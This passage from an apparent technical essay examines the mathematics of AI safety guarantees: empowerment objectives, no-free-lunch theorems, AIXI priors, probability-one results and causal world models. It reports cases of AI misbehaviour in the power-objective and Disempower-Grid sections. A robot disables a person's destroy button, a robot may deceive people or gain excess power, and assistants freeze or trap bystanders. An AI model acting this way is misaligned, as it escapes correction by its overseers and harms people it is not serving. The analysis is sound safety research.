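A goal, in their model, is a set of states that a person might want to reach. The robot estimates the probability V(g) that the person would achieve each goal g if they tried, and measures the person's power as

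I = log₂ Σ V(g)²,

where the sum covers all the goals in the model. Someone who can achieve any one of k goals for certain has a power of log₂ k, so two options give 1 bit and four give 2 bits. Squaring the probabilities rewards reliability. If someone has four goals and can achieve each with probability 1/2, the sum is 4 × 1/4 = 1 and their power is 0 bits.

The probabilities depend on how people behave, including their mistakes. Suppose a robot offers a menu of k options to someone who is e³ (about 20) times as likely to choose the option they want as any other given option. This person's power is highest with 19 options, when they get what they want 53% of the time and have 2.4 bits of power. With 1,000 options, they get what they want only 2% of the time and their power is −1.4 bits.

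In a simple test, a robot shared a gridworld with a simulated human who was stuck behind a locked door. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way, without being told which square the human wanted to reach. This is encouraging, but the test had only one human, so it couldn't show how the robot would treat people whose interests conflict.

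### Why not simply average everyone's power?

For more than one person, Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derive a formula from a list of requirements. One is that moving power from a more powerful person to a less powerful one should count as an improvement, as long as it doesn't reverse their positions. Another is that adding an all-powerful person to the population should make no difference. The result is

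P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI),

where the sum covers all the people and ξ controls how strongly the formula opposes inequality. Each person contributes a number that shrinks as their power grows, so people with little power dominate the sum. The reason for this is that a robot that maximised total power could achieve its aim by giving almost all of it to a few people.

Suppose a robot can either leave Ann and Ben with two options each, or give Ann 1,024 options and leave Ben with one.

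| | Ann's power | Ben's power | Plain average | P with ξ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two options each | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 | 0 |
| 1,024 options for Ann, one for Ben | 10 bits | 0 bits | 5 | −0.0014 |

A robot that maximises the average chooses the second arrangement. One that maximises P chooses the first, however many options Ann could have. When Ben has 0 bits, he alone contributes 1 to the sum, as much as he and Ann contribute together when they have 1 bit each. Heitzig and Potham chose ξ = 1 in 2025 to stop a robot from taking away anyone's last binary choice.

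But this protects Ben only against one other person. If a third person, Cara, also starts with two options, the sum is 1.5. Taking away Ben's choice and giving Ann and Cara more than four options each brings the sum below 1.5, so the robot does it. In general, according to Heitzig and Potham (2026), one person's last choice is safe against gains for k others if k is at most 2^ξ − 1. To protect one person against the other 8 billion, ξ would have to be about 33. P would then be close to a rule that considers only the least powerful people, and tiny gains for them could outweigh large losses for nearly everyone else.

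Measuring goals by the probability of achieving them avoids some problems of the previous approaches. Nobody can dominate the total by caring enormously about one outcome, and zero has a natural meaning, which is no chance of success. But this also removes information about how much each goal matters to people. Suppose the model contains 1,000 goals, all of which Ann can achieve, and one of them is to see her children. Losing that ability lowers her score by only about 0.0014 bits.

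As with the future-task method, the loss looks much larger if each goal describes a complete outcome, in this case a whole life. If half of these lives include seeing her children, she loses one bit. But she would lose just as much if she could no longer choose between two colours for her front door. Counting all goals equally does not match how people value them, even when every goal in the set is one that a person might have.

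Heitzig and Potham suggest a compromise in which the robot starts with no knowledge of people's goals, forms beliefs about them and weights the sum accordingly. This would give Ann's children more weight than her door if the beliefs were accurate. But the robot would again depend partly on learning human values, which the original proposal was meant to avoid.

A robot that increases human power overall can still override a particular human wish. In the model from 2026, a person may want to pause the robot, destroy it, do both or do neither. The robot usually enables the pause button but disables the destroy button, because destroying it would permanently deprive the person of its help. This leaves someone who wants the robot gone worse off. An objective based on adding up goals can allow this, but a non-obstructive AI couldn't do it if that person's goal were in S.

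Heitzig and Potham list other possible behaviours that people might not welcome. The robot might deceive people about one another's behaviour if false beliefs helped them coordinate, and it might gain more power than the people it helps. Heitzig and Potham aren't sure that these behaviours would be bad, since they would occur only when they increased total human power by this measure. But if the measure leaves out something people value, such as not being deceived, a higher score doesn't justify the behaviours. Heitzig and Potham call for independent attempts to make the whole approach fail.

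### The person left out of the average

Most AI assistants work for one person at a time, but what they do also affects other people. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) studies this with Disempower-Grid, a set of simulated 5 × 5 grids with walls and movable boxes. Each grid contains a user, a bystander and an assistant. The user and the bystander each try to reach a goal square, which moves whenever they reach it. The assistant learns to help only the user.

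Yang and colleagues compared two objectives for the assistant. With *goal inference*, the assistant works out where the user is trying to go and helps them get there. With *empowerment maximisation*, it ignores the user's goal and tries to increase how much the user's actions affect where the user will be three steps later. The user has 2 bits of empowerment if four different moves would reliably lead to four different squares, and none if they would end up in the same square whatever they did. Yang and colleagues measured the bystander's empowerment in the same way, and counted the bystander as disempowered if it was lower with the trained assistant than with one that acted at random.

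The table shows how often this happened, with 100 randomly generated layouts for each type of assistant.

| What the assistant can do | Empowerment maximisation | Goal inference |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The differences between the objectives are small enough to be due to chance in the first two rows, but not in the last two. A bystander's losses can therefore depend heavily on the assistant's objective even when the layouts are the same. More capable assistants weren't always worse for the bystander. An assistant that can move any box has more ways to help the user without getting in the bystander's way.

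Yang and colleagues then looked at some of the worst layouts for each type of assistant:

- An assistant that could only push boxes ended up standing on the bystander's goal for the rest of the episode. This happened with empowerment maximisation but not with goal inference.
- An assistant that could also pull them built a narrow passage out of boxes and stood in it until the user came that way.
- An assistant that could move any box left the bystander trapped in a corner. The user's goal never appeared there, so clearing the way brought the user no benefit.
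- An assistant that could freeze the bystander did so repeatedly when the user was nearby.

They suspect that freezing was so common with goal inference because the bystander's movements interfered with the user's route. But the empowerment calculation already assumes that the bystander moves at random, so the assistant may have less reason to stop it.

The percentages depend on the comparison with a random assistant. A random assistant sometimes frees a trapped bystander by accident, so a trained assistant that leaves the boxes alone counts as disempowering, even though the bystander would be no better off with no assistant. In the last row, a random assistant also sometimes freezes the bystander, which lowers the standard for the trained assistant and may partly explain the 27%. The grids are also tiny, and the bystander never learns to respond to the assistant. The experiment shows that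 helping one person can easily harm another, but it doesn't measure how often real assistants do so.

The theorem in the same paper comes mostly from adding up the bystander's losses and gains. Suppose that, compared with a random assistant, the trained one takes ten extra actions that help the user but take at least 0.3 bits each from the bystander. If everything else it does differently restores at most 2 bits, the bystander loses at least 1 bit overall. This can happen even though the bystander's losses don't affect the assistant's reward.

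Empowerment maximisation is as neutral as possible between the squares the user might want to reach, but this does not protect the bystander. The bystander's goals have probability zero under the distribution the assistant uses and positive probability among the goals we care about. The density ratio is therefore infinite, and no result about the user's average ability can bound the bystander's loss.

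An obvious remedy is to have the assistant maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried this on another set of 110 layouts. In 106 of them, an assistant that maximised only the user's empowerment had disempowered the bystander. The combined objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of these and made no significant difference in the rest. The bystander also reached its goals more often, but the user reached theirs less often.

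A plain sum still allows the assistant to take 1 bit from the bystander if the user gains 2. Heitzig and Potham's formula would forbid this trade if the bystander had only 1 bit left and the user already had at least 1, since only two people are involved. But either objective requires the assistant to know who is affected and what each of them can do, which gets harder with more bystanders. Anyone the designer forgets to include is in the same position as the bystander in the original experiment.

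## Averages over all problems and all environments

To avoid leaving anything out, a designer could average over every possible problem or every possible environment. The result would still depend on how much weight each case gets, and under some weightings every method gets the same score.

### Why all search methods tie

In 1997, David Wolpert and William Macready proved a no-free-lunch theorem for search. The theorem concerns functions that assign a value to each of a finite number of points. A search method checks the points one at a time without repeats, and can use the values it has found to decide where to look next. If every possible function is equally likely, all search methods perform equally well on average, so a method that moves towards better values finds the best one no sooner, on average, than a method that moves towards worse values.

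The smallest interesting example has three points in a row, each with a value of 0 or 1. The table shows how many checks it takes to find a 1 starting from each end, counting three if there is no 1.

| Values | Checks from the left | Checks from the right |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | 3 | 3 |
| 001 | 3 | 1 |
| 010 | 2 | 2 |
| 011 | 2 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 3 |
| 101 | 1 | 1 |
| 110 | 1 | 2 |
| 111 | 1 | 1 |
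| Average of all eight | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| Average of 000, 001, 011 and 111 | 2.25 | 1.5 |

More sophisticated methods also average 1.75 over all eight functions. Whichever points have already been checked, each remaining point is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the order of checking makes no difference on average. The last row covers only the functions that never decrease from left to right. Any 1s in these functions are at the right-hand end, so it is better to start there.

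Under a sharper version of the theorem, all methods perform equally on a set of equally likely functions if and only if the set is closed under reshuffling, meaning that it contains every rearrangement of each of its members. The set of four non-decreasing functions isn't closed, because it includes 001 but not 010. A closed set consists of complete orbits, like the orbits of reward functions discussed earlier. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, extend this to functions that aren't equally likely. All methods then perform equally if and only if functions in the same orbit have the same probability. Functions in different orbits can have different probabilities.

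Here, a tie means the methods perform equally on every measure that depends only on the values they find. If the condition fails, some method does better on at least one such measure, but it might not be the measure we care about, and the advantage could be tiny.

### Whether practical problems meet the condition

Very few sets of functions are closed under reshuffling. Functions that assign 0 or 1 to each of three points fall into four orbits, one for each possible number of 1s. Combining these orbits gives 15 non-empty closed sets, out of 255 non-empty sets. With ten points, only 2,047 of about 10³⁰⁸ non-empty sets are closed.

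This count doesn't settle whether the theorem matters in practice, because people don't choose problems by drawing sets of functions at random. The closed sets could be the ones we care about. Igel and Toussaint raise this possibility and answer it with a better argument, based on what practical problems are like.

In most practical problems, neighbouring points can't have wildly different values. Suppose that temperatures in a town vary by 40 degrees over a year but never by more than 15 from one day to the next. Reshuffling the days so that the hottest follows the coldest breaks the 15-degree limit. The set of realistic temperature records is therefore not closed under reshuffling, and a search method can benefit from looking near warm days for warmer ones. The same argument works if a function can have only a limited number of separate low points.

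Igel and Toussaint also remark that a randomly chosen distribution over functions meets the condition for a tie with probability zero. Yet the distribution in the original theorem, which makes all functions equally likely, does meet it.

No-free-lunch theorems support the advice in *From Performance to Understanding* (2025), a paper on automated algorithm design, to look for algorithms that suit a particular class of problems. People often cite the theorems to argue that general-purpose algorithms can't exist, but the theorems support that conclusion only if real problems are spread evenly over all possible ones.

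### Giving simple problems more weight

Learning has its own no-free-lunch theorem. In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) consider an unknown function that turns each whole number from 0 to 18 into a number in the same range. We observe that it turns 4 into 4, 8 into 8 and 11 into 11. These observations fit 19¹⁶ functions, which are evenly divided among the 19 possible answers for 0. If all functions are equally likely, we have learned nothing about what the function does to the other numbers. Most of us would guess that it turns 0 into 0, but under that assumption every other answer is just as likely.

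An obvious fix is to give simple functions more weight. Each function's weight is proportional to 2⁻ᴷ, where K is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. A function that needs a 10-bit program gets 1,024 times the weight of one that needs 20 bits. Every function still gets some weight.

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, proved that this weighting breaks the tie. Suppose a learner has to label cases as 0 or 1, and all but a few are already labelled, all with a 1. The function that always gives 1 has a very short program, so it keeps a substantial weight however many cases there are. A function with an exception among the last few cases needs a program that specifies where the exception is, and that program gets longer as the number of cases grows. Guessing 1 therefore beats chance on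 average. But the theorem doesn't specify by how much, and Lattimore and Hutter call it "extremely weak".

Their other result is more useful because it doesn't average over problems. It bounds the error of a learner that always picks the simplest function that fits the labelled cases, and the bound depends on how complex each problem is. Suppose there are a million cases, a tenth of them labelled, and the true rule has a 500-bit program. Even if the constants in the bound add up to 1,000 bits, the learner gets at most about 1.5% of the unlabelled cases wrong. The bound is useless for a rule as complex as a list of random labels.

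The labelled cases also have to be varied. Lattimore and Hutter describe 16 four-digit binary strings, where the correct label is the first digit. If the learner sees labels only for the first eight strings, which all start with 0, the simplest rule that fits is probably "always 0", which is wrong for the other eight. If coin tosses decide which labels the learner sees, the learner will probably find the right rule.

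Real problems seem to be simple in roughly this sense. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024) used trained neural networks to compress the labels of real datasets, which would be almost impossible if the labels were random. They also rearranged tables, such as airline delay records, into images and gave them to networks designed for vision. The networks still generalised, although the data had no spatial structure. Even language models with random, untrained weights assigned higher probability to simple number sequences. Goldblum and colleagues conclude that no-free-lunch theorems do little to restrict learning in practice.

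Ebtekar and colleagues broadly agree, but they point out that simplicity depends on the language used to describe functions. For any distribution, we can invent a language in which the most likely functions have the shortest descriptions, so any preference can count as a preference for simplicity. Past success can't justify the choice of language by itself either. If every sequence of problems is equally likely, we can learn nothing about the next problem from the ones we have already solved. The evidence from real datasets is still a good practical reason to expect networks to work on similar problems, but it is a weaker reason to trust them on problems unlike any that people have tested.

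### Simple functions that are hard to search

For search, weighting by simplicity helps less. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter, 2016) proved that some methods do better than others when there are enough points. But the average number of checks needed to find the highest value still grows in proportion to the number of points, whatever the method.

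The reason is that some simple functions are hard to search. Suppose a function is 1 at a single point and 0 everywhere else, like a lock that opens with only one code. With a million points, describing this function takes about 20 bits to specify the right point, plus a fixed number to describe the kind of function, whereas a typical function with values of 0 and 1 takes about a million bits. Each failed check rules out one point and gives no information about the rest, so if every point is equally likely to be the right one, any method needs 500,000.5 checks on average. Together, these functions have at least a fixed share of the total weight, however many points there are. If that share is 1%, the average over all functions is at least 5,000 checks for a million points and 50,000 for ten million.

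Everitt and colleagues argue more generally that every reasonably simple search method has a simple worst case. For any method that a computer can run, a short program can try the method on every possible function and output the one on which it does worst, so that function is almost as simple as the method itself. They caution that the effect on the average may be small, because the weights can be minute. If the method takes 100 bits to describe, its worst case might have a weight of around 2⁻¹⁰⁰, which would hardly change the average. This is reassuring if problems arise naturally, but an opponent with enough computing power could use the same short program to find a function that defeats the method.

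### An agent that is optimal on average

Marcus Hutter's AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer could run exactly, extends this weighting from functions to environments. At each step it takes an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. Its environment is unknown, so it assigns a weight to every computable environment, with more weight on simpler ones, and updates the weights after each step. It then chooses the action with the highest expected total of discounted rewards.

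Shane Legg and Hutter proposed measuring intelligence in the same way. An agent's score is

Σ w(ν) V(ν),

where the sum covers all computable environments ν, w(ν) is the weight of an environment and V(ν) is the value the agent achieves there, on a scale from 0 to 1. AIXI has the highest possible score by definition, provided that it uses the same weights as the test. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still treats AIXI as the upper limit of this measure and describes its weighting as mathematically motivated rather than arbitrary. Others disagree. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to simplicity as a reason for the weights.

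The weights depend on the programming language, or more precisely on which universal computer runs the programs. For prediction, this choice matters little in the long run, because switching languages changes complexities by no more than the length of a translation program. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that for AIXI the choice can matter a lot even in the long run.

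A *dogmatic prior* can be built around any policy that a computer can carry out, such as always pulling the left lever of a two-lever machine. In the version in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016), every environment gets a twin that behaves identically as long as the agent follows this policy, but gives a reward of 0 forever once the agent departs from it. The construction then moves 99% of each environment's weight to its twin.

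Suppose the left lever pays 0.1 per pull and the right one would pay 0.9. An agent that has only pulled the left lever expects about 0.1 per step if it carries on. It believes that trying the right lever would yield 0 per step with probability 99% and at most 1 otherwise, so it expects no more than 0.01 from switching. It therefore keeps pulling the left lever. It never discovers its mistake, because each environment and its twin produce the same observations as long as the agent pulls only the left lever.

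Every computable environment still has a positive weight, at least 1% of its original one. The agent is optimal on average under these weights, yet it fails at one of the simplest tasks in the study of learning. Similarly, Leike and Hutter describe an agent that is rewarded for each binary digit it predicts correctly but gets only a third right, when random guesses would get half.

They also construct an *indifference prior* for an agent with a fixed lifetime. The computer scrambles the agent's actions with random bits before they reach the environment. Since the agent doesn't know the bits, no action looks better than any other, so every policy is optimal.

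The choice of weights affects intelligence scores just as badly. An environment can give a reward of 0 forever if the agent takes AIXI's first action, and a reward of 1 forever if it takes any other. If the test gives this environment 99% of the weight, AIXI scores at most 0.01 and any agent that takes a different first action scores at least 0.99. With suitable weights, even an agent that does nothing can score as close to the maximum as we like.

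These weightings are contrived. Leike and Hutter say we should consider the computers behind them unnatural, but nobody has a satisfactory definition of a natural computer. One attempt was to rank computers by how easily each can simulate the others, but no stable ranking exists. We could also accept only computers that are easy to simulate on some standard machine, but then we would have to choose the standard machine. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) offers a partial answer, which is that a class of computers suited to prediction can't allow arbitrary weights. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), which builds on AIXI, acknowledges that a bad choice of computer can stop its agent from ever learning to act well.

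One exception is an agent that cares only about its next reward. The threat of endless punishment can't deter it, and AIXI predicts sequences well when it is set up this way. Agents can also overcome bad weightings if they consider only environments where no mistake is permanent and look further and further ahead. But restricting them to such environments excludes the irreversible accidents that a safety guarantee most needs to cover.

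### Doing without weights

AIXI is also *Pareto optimal*, a form of optimality that needs no weights. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. But Leike and Hutter proved that every policy is Pareto optimal when the class includes all computable environments.

A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. When all computable environments are included, every policy meets this standard. If policies A and B act differently at some point, some computable environment leads the agent to that point, then gives a reward of 1 forever if it acts like A and 0 forever if it doesn't. A does better than B in that environment, so B can't be at least as good as A everywhere. Even a policy of always driving a car off the nearest cliff is Pareto optimal, because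 some computable environment rewards it.

So removing the weights doesn't help if the class still contains every environment. The comparison is meaningful only if someone excludes the environments that reward driving off cliffs, which requires a view about which environments are realistic.

### When the weighting is only convenient

Theorists often choose weights because they are easy to work with or seem neutral. Equal weights make functions easy to count, and simplicity weights give some probability to everything. Unlike the continuous distributions discussed earlier, simplicity weights give a finite density ratio for any fixed environment. If an environment has weight 2⁻ᴷ and the average loss is at most ε, its own loss is at most 2ᴷε. But when K is 30, the average loss has to be below about a billionth for this bound to guarantee anything. A program that simulated a hospital in useful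 detail would be far longer than 30 bits.

A convenient weighting does less damage in prediction. Suppose a predictor combines many programs and gives the best one a weight of only 2⁻²⁰. Under the standard logarithmic measure of error, its total loss exceeds that program's by at most 20 bits, even over a million predictions. The data correct the weights, and the predictor's guesses don't affect what it sees next. The lever-pulling agent's loss has no such limit. It loses 0.8 at every step because its weights keep it from trying the action whose result would correct them.

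Ebtekar and colleagues propose a less arbitrary weighting for prediction, which favours programs that are short given all the information the predictor already has. Another predictor can do substantially better only if its program contains extra information about the data. This largely removes the problem of choosing a language, since any language we can use is part of the information the predictor already has. The guarantee implies that no realistic alternative would predict much better, but the predictions could still be poor. It also doesn't cover actions, so the lever-pulling agent could correctly predict every reward it receives and still never try the better lever.

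## Guarantees that hold with probability one

A continuous distribution over objectives, unlike a weighting by simplicity, gives each objective probability zero. A theorem that holds "with probability one" or "for almost all" objectives can therefore fail for any objective we name, and even for all the objectives anyone could write down at once.

### How much a set of measure zero can contain

Any objective that a person can write down is a finite string of symbols. We can list all such strings by length, and alphabetically within each length, so the set of describable objectives is *countable*, meaning that its members can be numbered. A continuous distribution gives each single objective probability zero, and the probability of a countable set is the sum of its members' probabilities. The describable objectives, which include every reward function that a computer program could calculate,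 therefore have a total probability of zero.

The statement "nobody can write down this agent's objective" is true with probability one for a random agent, but false for every objective that anyone will ever give a machine. Nobody would propose it as a safety guarantee. Most real theorems leave out much less, such as the objectives with exact ties between states. But we can tell this only by looking at which objectives are left out, because the probability is one in both cases.

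Exceptional sets can also be too large to list. The Cantor set is built by removing the middle third of the interval from 0 to 1, then the middle third of each remaining piece, and so on. After 20 rounds, the remaining pieces have a total length of about 0.0003. The points that survive every round form the Cantor set, which has length zero but is too large to list. Belot (2013), in *Bayesian Orgulity*, a philosophical paper on overconfident learners, notes that stretching some parts of the line and squeezing others can give this set a length of 1/2. Some continuous distributions therefore give the Cantor set a probability of 1/2, so whether it is negligible depends on the distribution. The describable objectives, however, have probability zero under every continuous distribution.

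Mathematicians also have a notion of smallness that doesn't use probability. A set of numbers is *nowhere dense* if every interval, however short, contains a shorter one that misses the set. A set is *meagre* if it is the union of a finite or infinite list of nowhere dense sets. A number drawn uniformly from between 0 and 1 can still land in a meagre set with probability one. The set of normal numbers in that interval is an example. A number is *normal* if, in every base, all blocks of digits of the same length appear equally often in the long run.

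In the long run, half the binary digits of a normal number are ones. Zaffora Blando, in *Pride and Probability*, uses the sequences with this property as an example of a meagre set with probability one. For any fixed starting digit, take the set of sequences in which the share of ones stays between 40% and 60% from that digit onwards. However a sequence begins, a long enough run of ones will push the share above 60%. If 50 of the first 100 digits are ones, for example, 30 more ones bring the share to about 62%. Every interval therefore contains a shorter one with no sequences from the set, so the set is nowhere dense. Every normal number belongs to such a set for some starting digit, and there are only countably many starting digits, so the normal numbers form a meagre set.

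Belot also describes a game that makes meagreness more intuitive. Two players take turns adding as many digits as they like to a number. At every turn, the second player can add enough ones to push the share of ones above 60%, so the result is never normal, whatever the first player does. The second player can keep the number out of a set exactly when the set is meagre. So someone who picks only some of the digits can sometimes easily prevent an outcome that would be certain if chance picked them all.

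Meagreness doesn't help protect human objectives, though. Every countable set of numbers is meagre and has measure zero, so the describable objectives are negligible by both standards.

### When continuity covers the excluded cases

A guarantee that holds with probability one extends to every objective under two conditions. The loss L(R) must change only slightly when R changes slightly, and the distribution must give positive probability to every region around every objective, however small. Suppose the loss is at most t with probability one, but some objective has a loss of t + 0.1. All sufficiently similar objectives would then also have a loss above t, and together they would have positive probability, which contradicts the guarantee.

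Attainable utility changes continuously with the reward function. If no state's reward changes by more than 0.01 and the discount rate is 0.9, an agent's attainable utility changes by at most 0.1. The regret of a fixed policy is the best attainable utility minus the policy's own utility, and both change continuously with the reward function. A bound on regret that holds with probability one therefore also holds for the describable objectives.

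However, an agent's behavior can change abruptly. Tarsney's strongest result doesn't extend to an agent that is indifferent between all outcomes, because such an agent may choose either position even though the more powerful one is worth no less to it. Similarly, a robot that only has to mow a lawn is indifferent to whether it leaves the gate open, so its tie-breaking rule determines whether the dog gets out.

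### Learners that converge for almost every truth

A Bayesian learner starts with a *prior*, which assigns probabilities to the possible truths, and updates it as data come in. The mathematician Joseph Doob proved in 1949 that, roughly, if any method can find the truth from unlimited data, a Bayesian learner will also find it for almost every possible truth. "Almost every" means all except a set of truths to which the learner's own prior gives probability zero. A learner that starts out certain that a coin lands heads one time in three therefore satisfies the theorem, although it will be right about only one kind of coin.

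In *On the Asymptotic Behavior of Bayes' Estimates in the Discrete Case* (1963), the statistician David Freedman considers Doob's result completely satisfactory if the truth is drawn at random from a known distribution. But if the truth is fixed and we chose the prior because it makes calculation easy, we need to know which truths the method fails to find, and ideally there should be none. An AI system that learns what a person wants is in this second situation unless its designers know how human objectives are distributed.

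One remedy is to spread the prior widely, which Freedman proved works when observations have finitely many possible values, as with a coin or a die. The learner then converges to a truth exactly when its prior gives positive probability to every region around that truth. When infinitely many values are possible, this condition is not enough. For any such truth and any wrong answer, Freedman could construct a prior that meets this condition but leads the learner to the wrong answer.

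An example shows how this can happen. Suppose each observation is the number of tosses a fair coin needs to land heads for the first time. The probability of needing k tosses is 1/2ᵏ, which is called a geometric distribution. The learner's prior contains two kinds of hypothesis:

- The coin lands heads one time in four. This is wrong, but it gets about 94% of the probability.
- The coin is fair, but heads never takes more than m tosses. There is one such hypothesis for each m, with a prior probability of 2 to the power −4ᵐ.

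The fair-coin hypotheses get as close to the truth as we like. With m = 20, no event's probability is off by more than a millionth. But each is ruled out forever the first time heads takes more than m tosses to appear, which is certain to happen eventually. The surviving hypotheses are even closer to the truth, though they started with far less probability.

| Observations | Typical longest wait for heads | Prior probability of the surviving fair-coin hypotheses | How strongly the data favour a fair coin |
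|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 tosses | about 2⁻²⁵⁶ | 2⁴ to 1 |
| 100 | 8 tosses | about 2⁻⁶⁵⁵³⁶ | 2⁴² to 1 |
| 1,000 | 11 tosses | about 2⁻⁴¹⁹⁴³⁰⁴ | 2⁴¹⁵ to 1 |

With probability one, the learner becomes increasingly certain that the coin lands heads one time in four, even though the evidence for a fair coin grows quickly. This is consistent with Doob's theorem because the prior assigns probability zero to the exact truth.

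The failure is easy to fix once we know about it. If the learner had given the fair coin a prior probability of one in a million, about 50 observations would usually have been enough to overcome that low prior. Freedman blamed such failures on priors with a strong prejudice about rare outcomes. He found a simple condition that limits the prejudice, and constructed priors that succeed whatever the truth is.

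Such good priors are unusual by the topological standard, however. According to later work by Freedman that Belot describes, when infinitely many outcomes are possible, a learner with a typical prior finds the truth only if it lies in a meagre set, even though the prior gives positive probability to every region. Learners can also fail with priors that weren't designed to fail. Diaconis and Freedman showed in *Consistency of Bayes Estimates* (1986) that a learner using a Dirichlet prior, a standard choice in statistics, can fail to find the centre of a distribution. The statistician Andrew Barron replied that the Dirichlet prior was a poor choice for this problem. That seems fair, but Doob's theorem holds for poor choices too, so we can't use it to identify them.

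### The charge of overconfidence

Belot objects that Bayesian learners can't acknowledge such failures in advance. Suppose a learner sees an endless sequence of zeros and ones, one digit at a time, and has to judge whether the digits are all zeros from some point on. No finite number of digits can settle this. Suppose the learner is also open-minded, meaning that whatever it has seen, some further digits would raise its probability for "yes" to at least 1/2 and others would lower it below 1/2. Someone choosing the digits can then keep it changing its mind forever.

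By the topological standard, nearly all sequences have this effect on an open-minded learner, yet the learner assigns probability zero to seeing one. Adjusting the prior doesn't solve the problem, because Belot shows that every prior fails for infinitely many sequences. Belot objects that Bayesian learners' theory of rationality requires them to be certain of success. Belot doesn't fault them for the failure itself, since the task is intractable and other methods fail too.

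Some philosophers reply that topology is irrelevant here. Simon Huttegger argues that topology concerns closeness and limits, while probability concerns rational belief, so a set's topological size shouldn't determine how likely anyone thinks it is. This is a good answer to the claim that failure is "typical", but it doesn't show that the learner's confidence is justified.

Elga, in *Bayesian Humility*, instead gives up countable additivity, the rule that the probability of an infinite list of mutually exclusive possibilities is the sum of their individual probabilities. A Bayesian who rejects this rule can consistently doubt that their opinions will converge to the truth. The same rule implied that the describable objectives have a total probability of zero. Without it, each could have probability zero while together they had probability one. But rejecting the rule only permits doubt, and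 doesn't show which truths the learner will miss.

Zaffora Blando shows that a learner converges to the right answer for every sequence if the answer is a continuous quantity and the prior gives every finite string of digits a positive probability. For example, if the learner sees the binary digits of a temperature one by one, each digit narrows down the answer, whatever comes later. Whether a sequence ends in zeros forever is not continuous, because two sequences can agree on their first million digits and still have different answers. Zaffora Blando also finds broader classes of questions for which success is typical both in probability and topologically, but every sufficiently complex class contains questions for which success is topologically rare.

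Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando (2025), in *Schnorr Randomness and Effective Bayesian Consistency and Inconsistency*, go further towards identifying which truths Bayesian learners find. They prove that under certain conditions a learner finds every truth that is *Schnorr random*, which roughly means that no computable test of a certain kind can distinguish it from a typical draw from the prior. If a program can compute both the prior and the truth, and the prior is continuous, the truth can't be Schnorr random. So the theorem doesn't guarantee that a learner finds the truths we could write down, though it may still find many of them. They also prove that in Freedman's setting, some truths that a program can compute are not learned in their sense.

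### Recovering a causal model from behaviour

Another almost-all result concerns what a capable agent must know. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that an agent that copes well with a large enough set of changes to its environment must have learned which things in that environment cause which. We can also reconstruct this causal model from the agent's choices. This could be useful for safety because formal definitions of harm, deception and manipulation often rely on a causal model. (*General agents contain world models* (2025) studies agents that adapt to new goals instead of new environments.)

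The reconstruction works by finding the point at which the agent changes its bet. Suppose an agent bets on whether a lamp is on or off. When a certain switch is up, the lamp is on 80% of the time. We don't know this figure, but we can tell the agent that we will put the switch up with probability q and otherwise turn the lamp off directly. The lamp is then on with probability 0.8q, so the agent switches its bet from "off" to "on" once q exceeds 0.625. Dividing 0.5 by 0.625 gives us the unknown figure, 0.8. If the same procedure gives a different figure with the switch down, the switch affects the lamp.

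The theorem holds for almost all settings of the environment's probabilities and the agent's payoffs. Richens and Everitt show that the exceptions must satisfy certain polynomial equations, whose solutions have measure zero. In one exception, the agent's payoff is its own choice plus a random amount Y with mean zero, and a variable X affects only how widely Y varies. Changing X never changes the best choice, so we can't learn anything about X from the agent's choices. A person living with the consequences might care a great deal about how widely they vary.

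Richens and Everitt note that if the environments we expect to encounter follow any smooth distribution, we will meet an exception with probability zero. But people and evolution don't pick environments from a smooth distribution. Statisticians have the same problem with *faithfulness*, the assumption that variables are unrelated in the data only when the causal structure requires it. Suppose a 10-degree fall in outdoor temperature would cool a house by 4 degrees, but also makes a thermostat turn up the heating enough to warm it by 4 degrees. Indoor and outdoor temperatures are then unrelated in the data, although one affects the other. If we drew the strength of each effect at random, they would cancel exactly with probability zero, but engineers choose the strengths so that they do cancel.

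The philosopher Holly Andersen has argued that we should expect such cancellation in systems selected for stability, like living bodies. In these cases the density ratio is infinite, because selection concentrates probability on a set to which the assumed distribution gives probability zero.

The thermostat alone wouldn't make Richens and Everitt's method fail. Their agent has to handle interventions that include holding the heating fixed, which would reveal the effect of the weather. But this requirement makes the theorem's conditions hard to meet. The theorem also assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect the part of the environment that determines its payoff, which excludes most control problems. Richens and Everitt expect they could remove this restriction.

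Near-cancellation is also a concern, because finite data can't distinguish a very weak relation from none. Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2013), in *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference*, measured how common near-exceptions are. They generated random networks of ten variables, each directly linked to two others on average, and drew the strength of every link uniformly between −1 and 1. They then looked for correlations that should not be zero but were close to it, including those calculated with other variables held constant.

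| Correlations that count as nearly zero | Share of networks with at least one |
|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | nearly 100% |
| Below 0.01 | about 90% |
| Below 0.001 | about 70% |

So exceptions with probability zero can become the usual case once we allow for a small error. The share of exceptions also rises as networks get larger or have more links. Removing weak links helps in sparse networks but makes little difference in dense ones, where effects can cancel along many routes. These figures concern methods that infer causes from correlations, so they don't directly measure how well we could reconstruct an agent's model. But Richens and Everitt's reconstruction has a similar limit. It is exact only for an agent with no regret, and it can miss more weak causal links as the agent's regret increases.

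### Whether training can reach perfect safety

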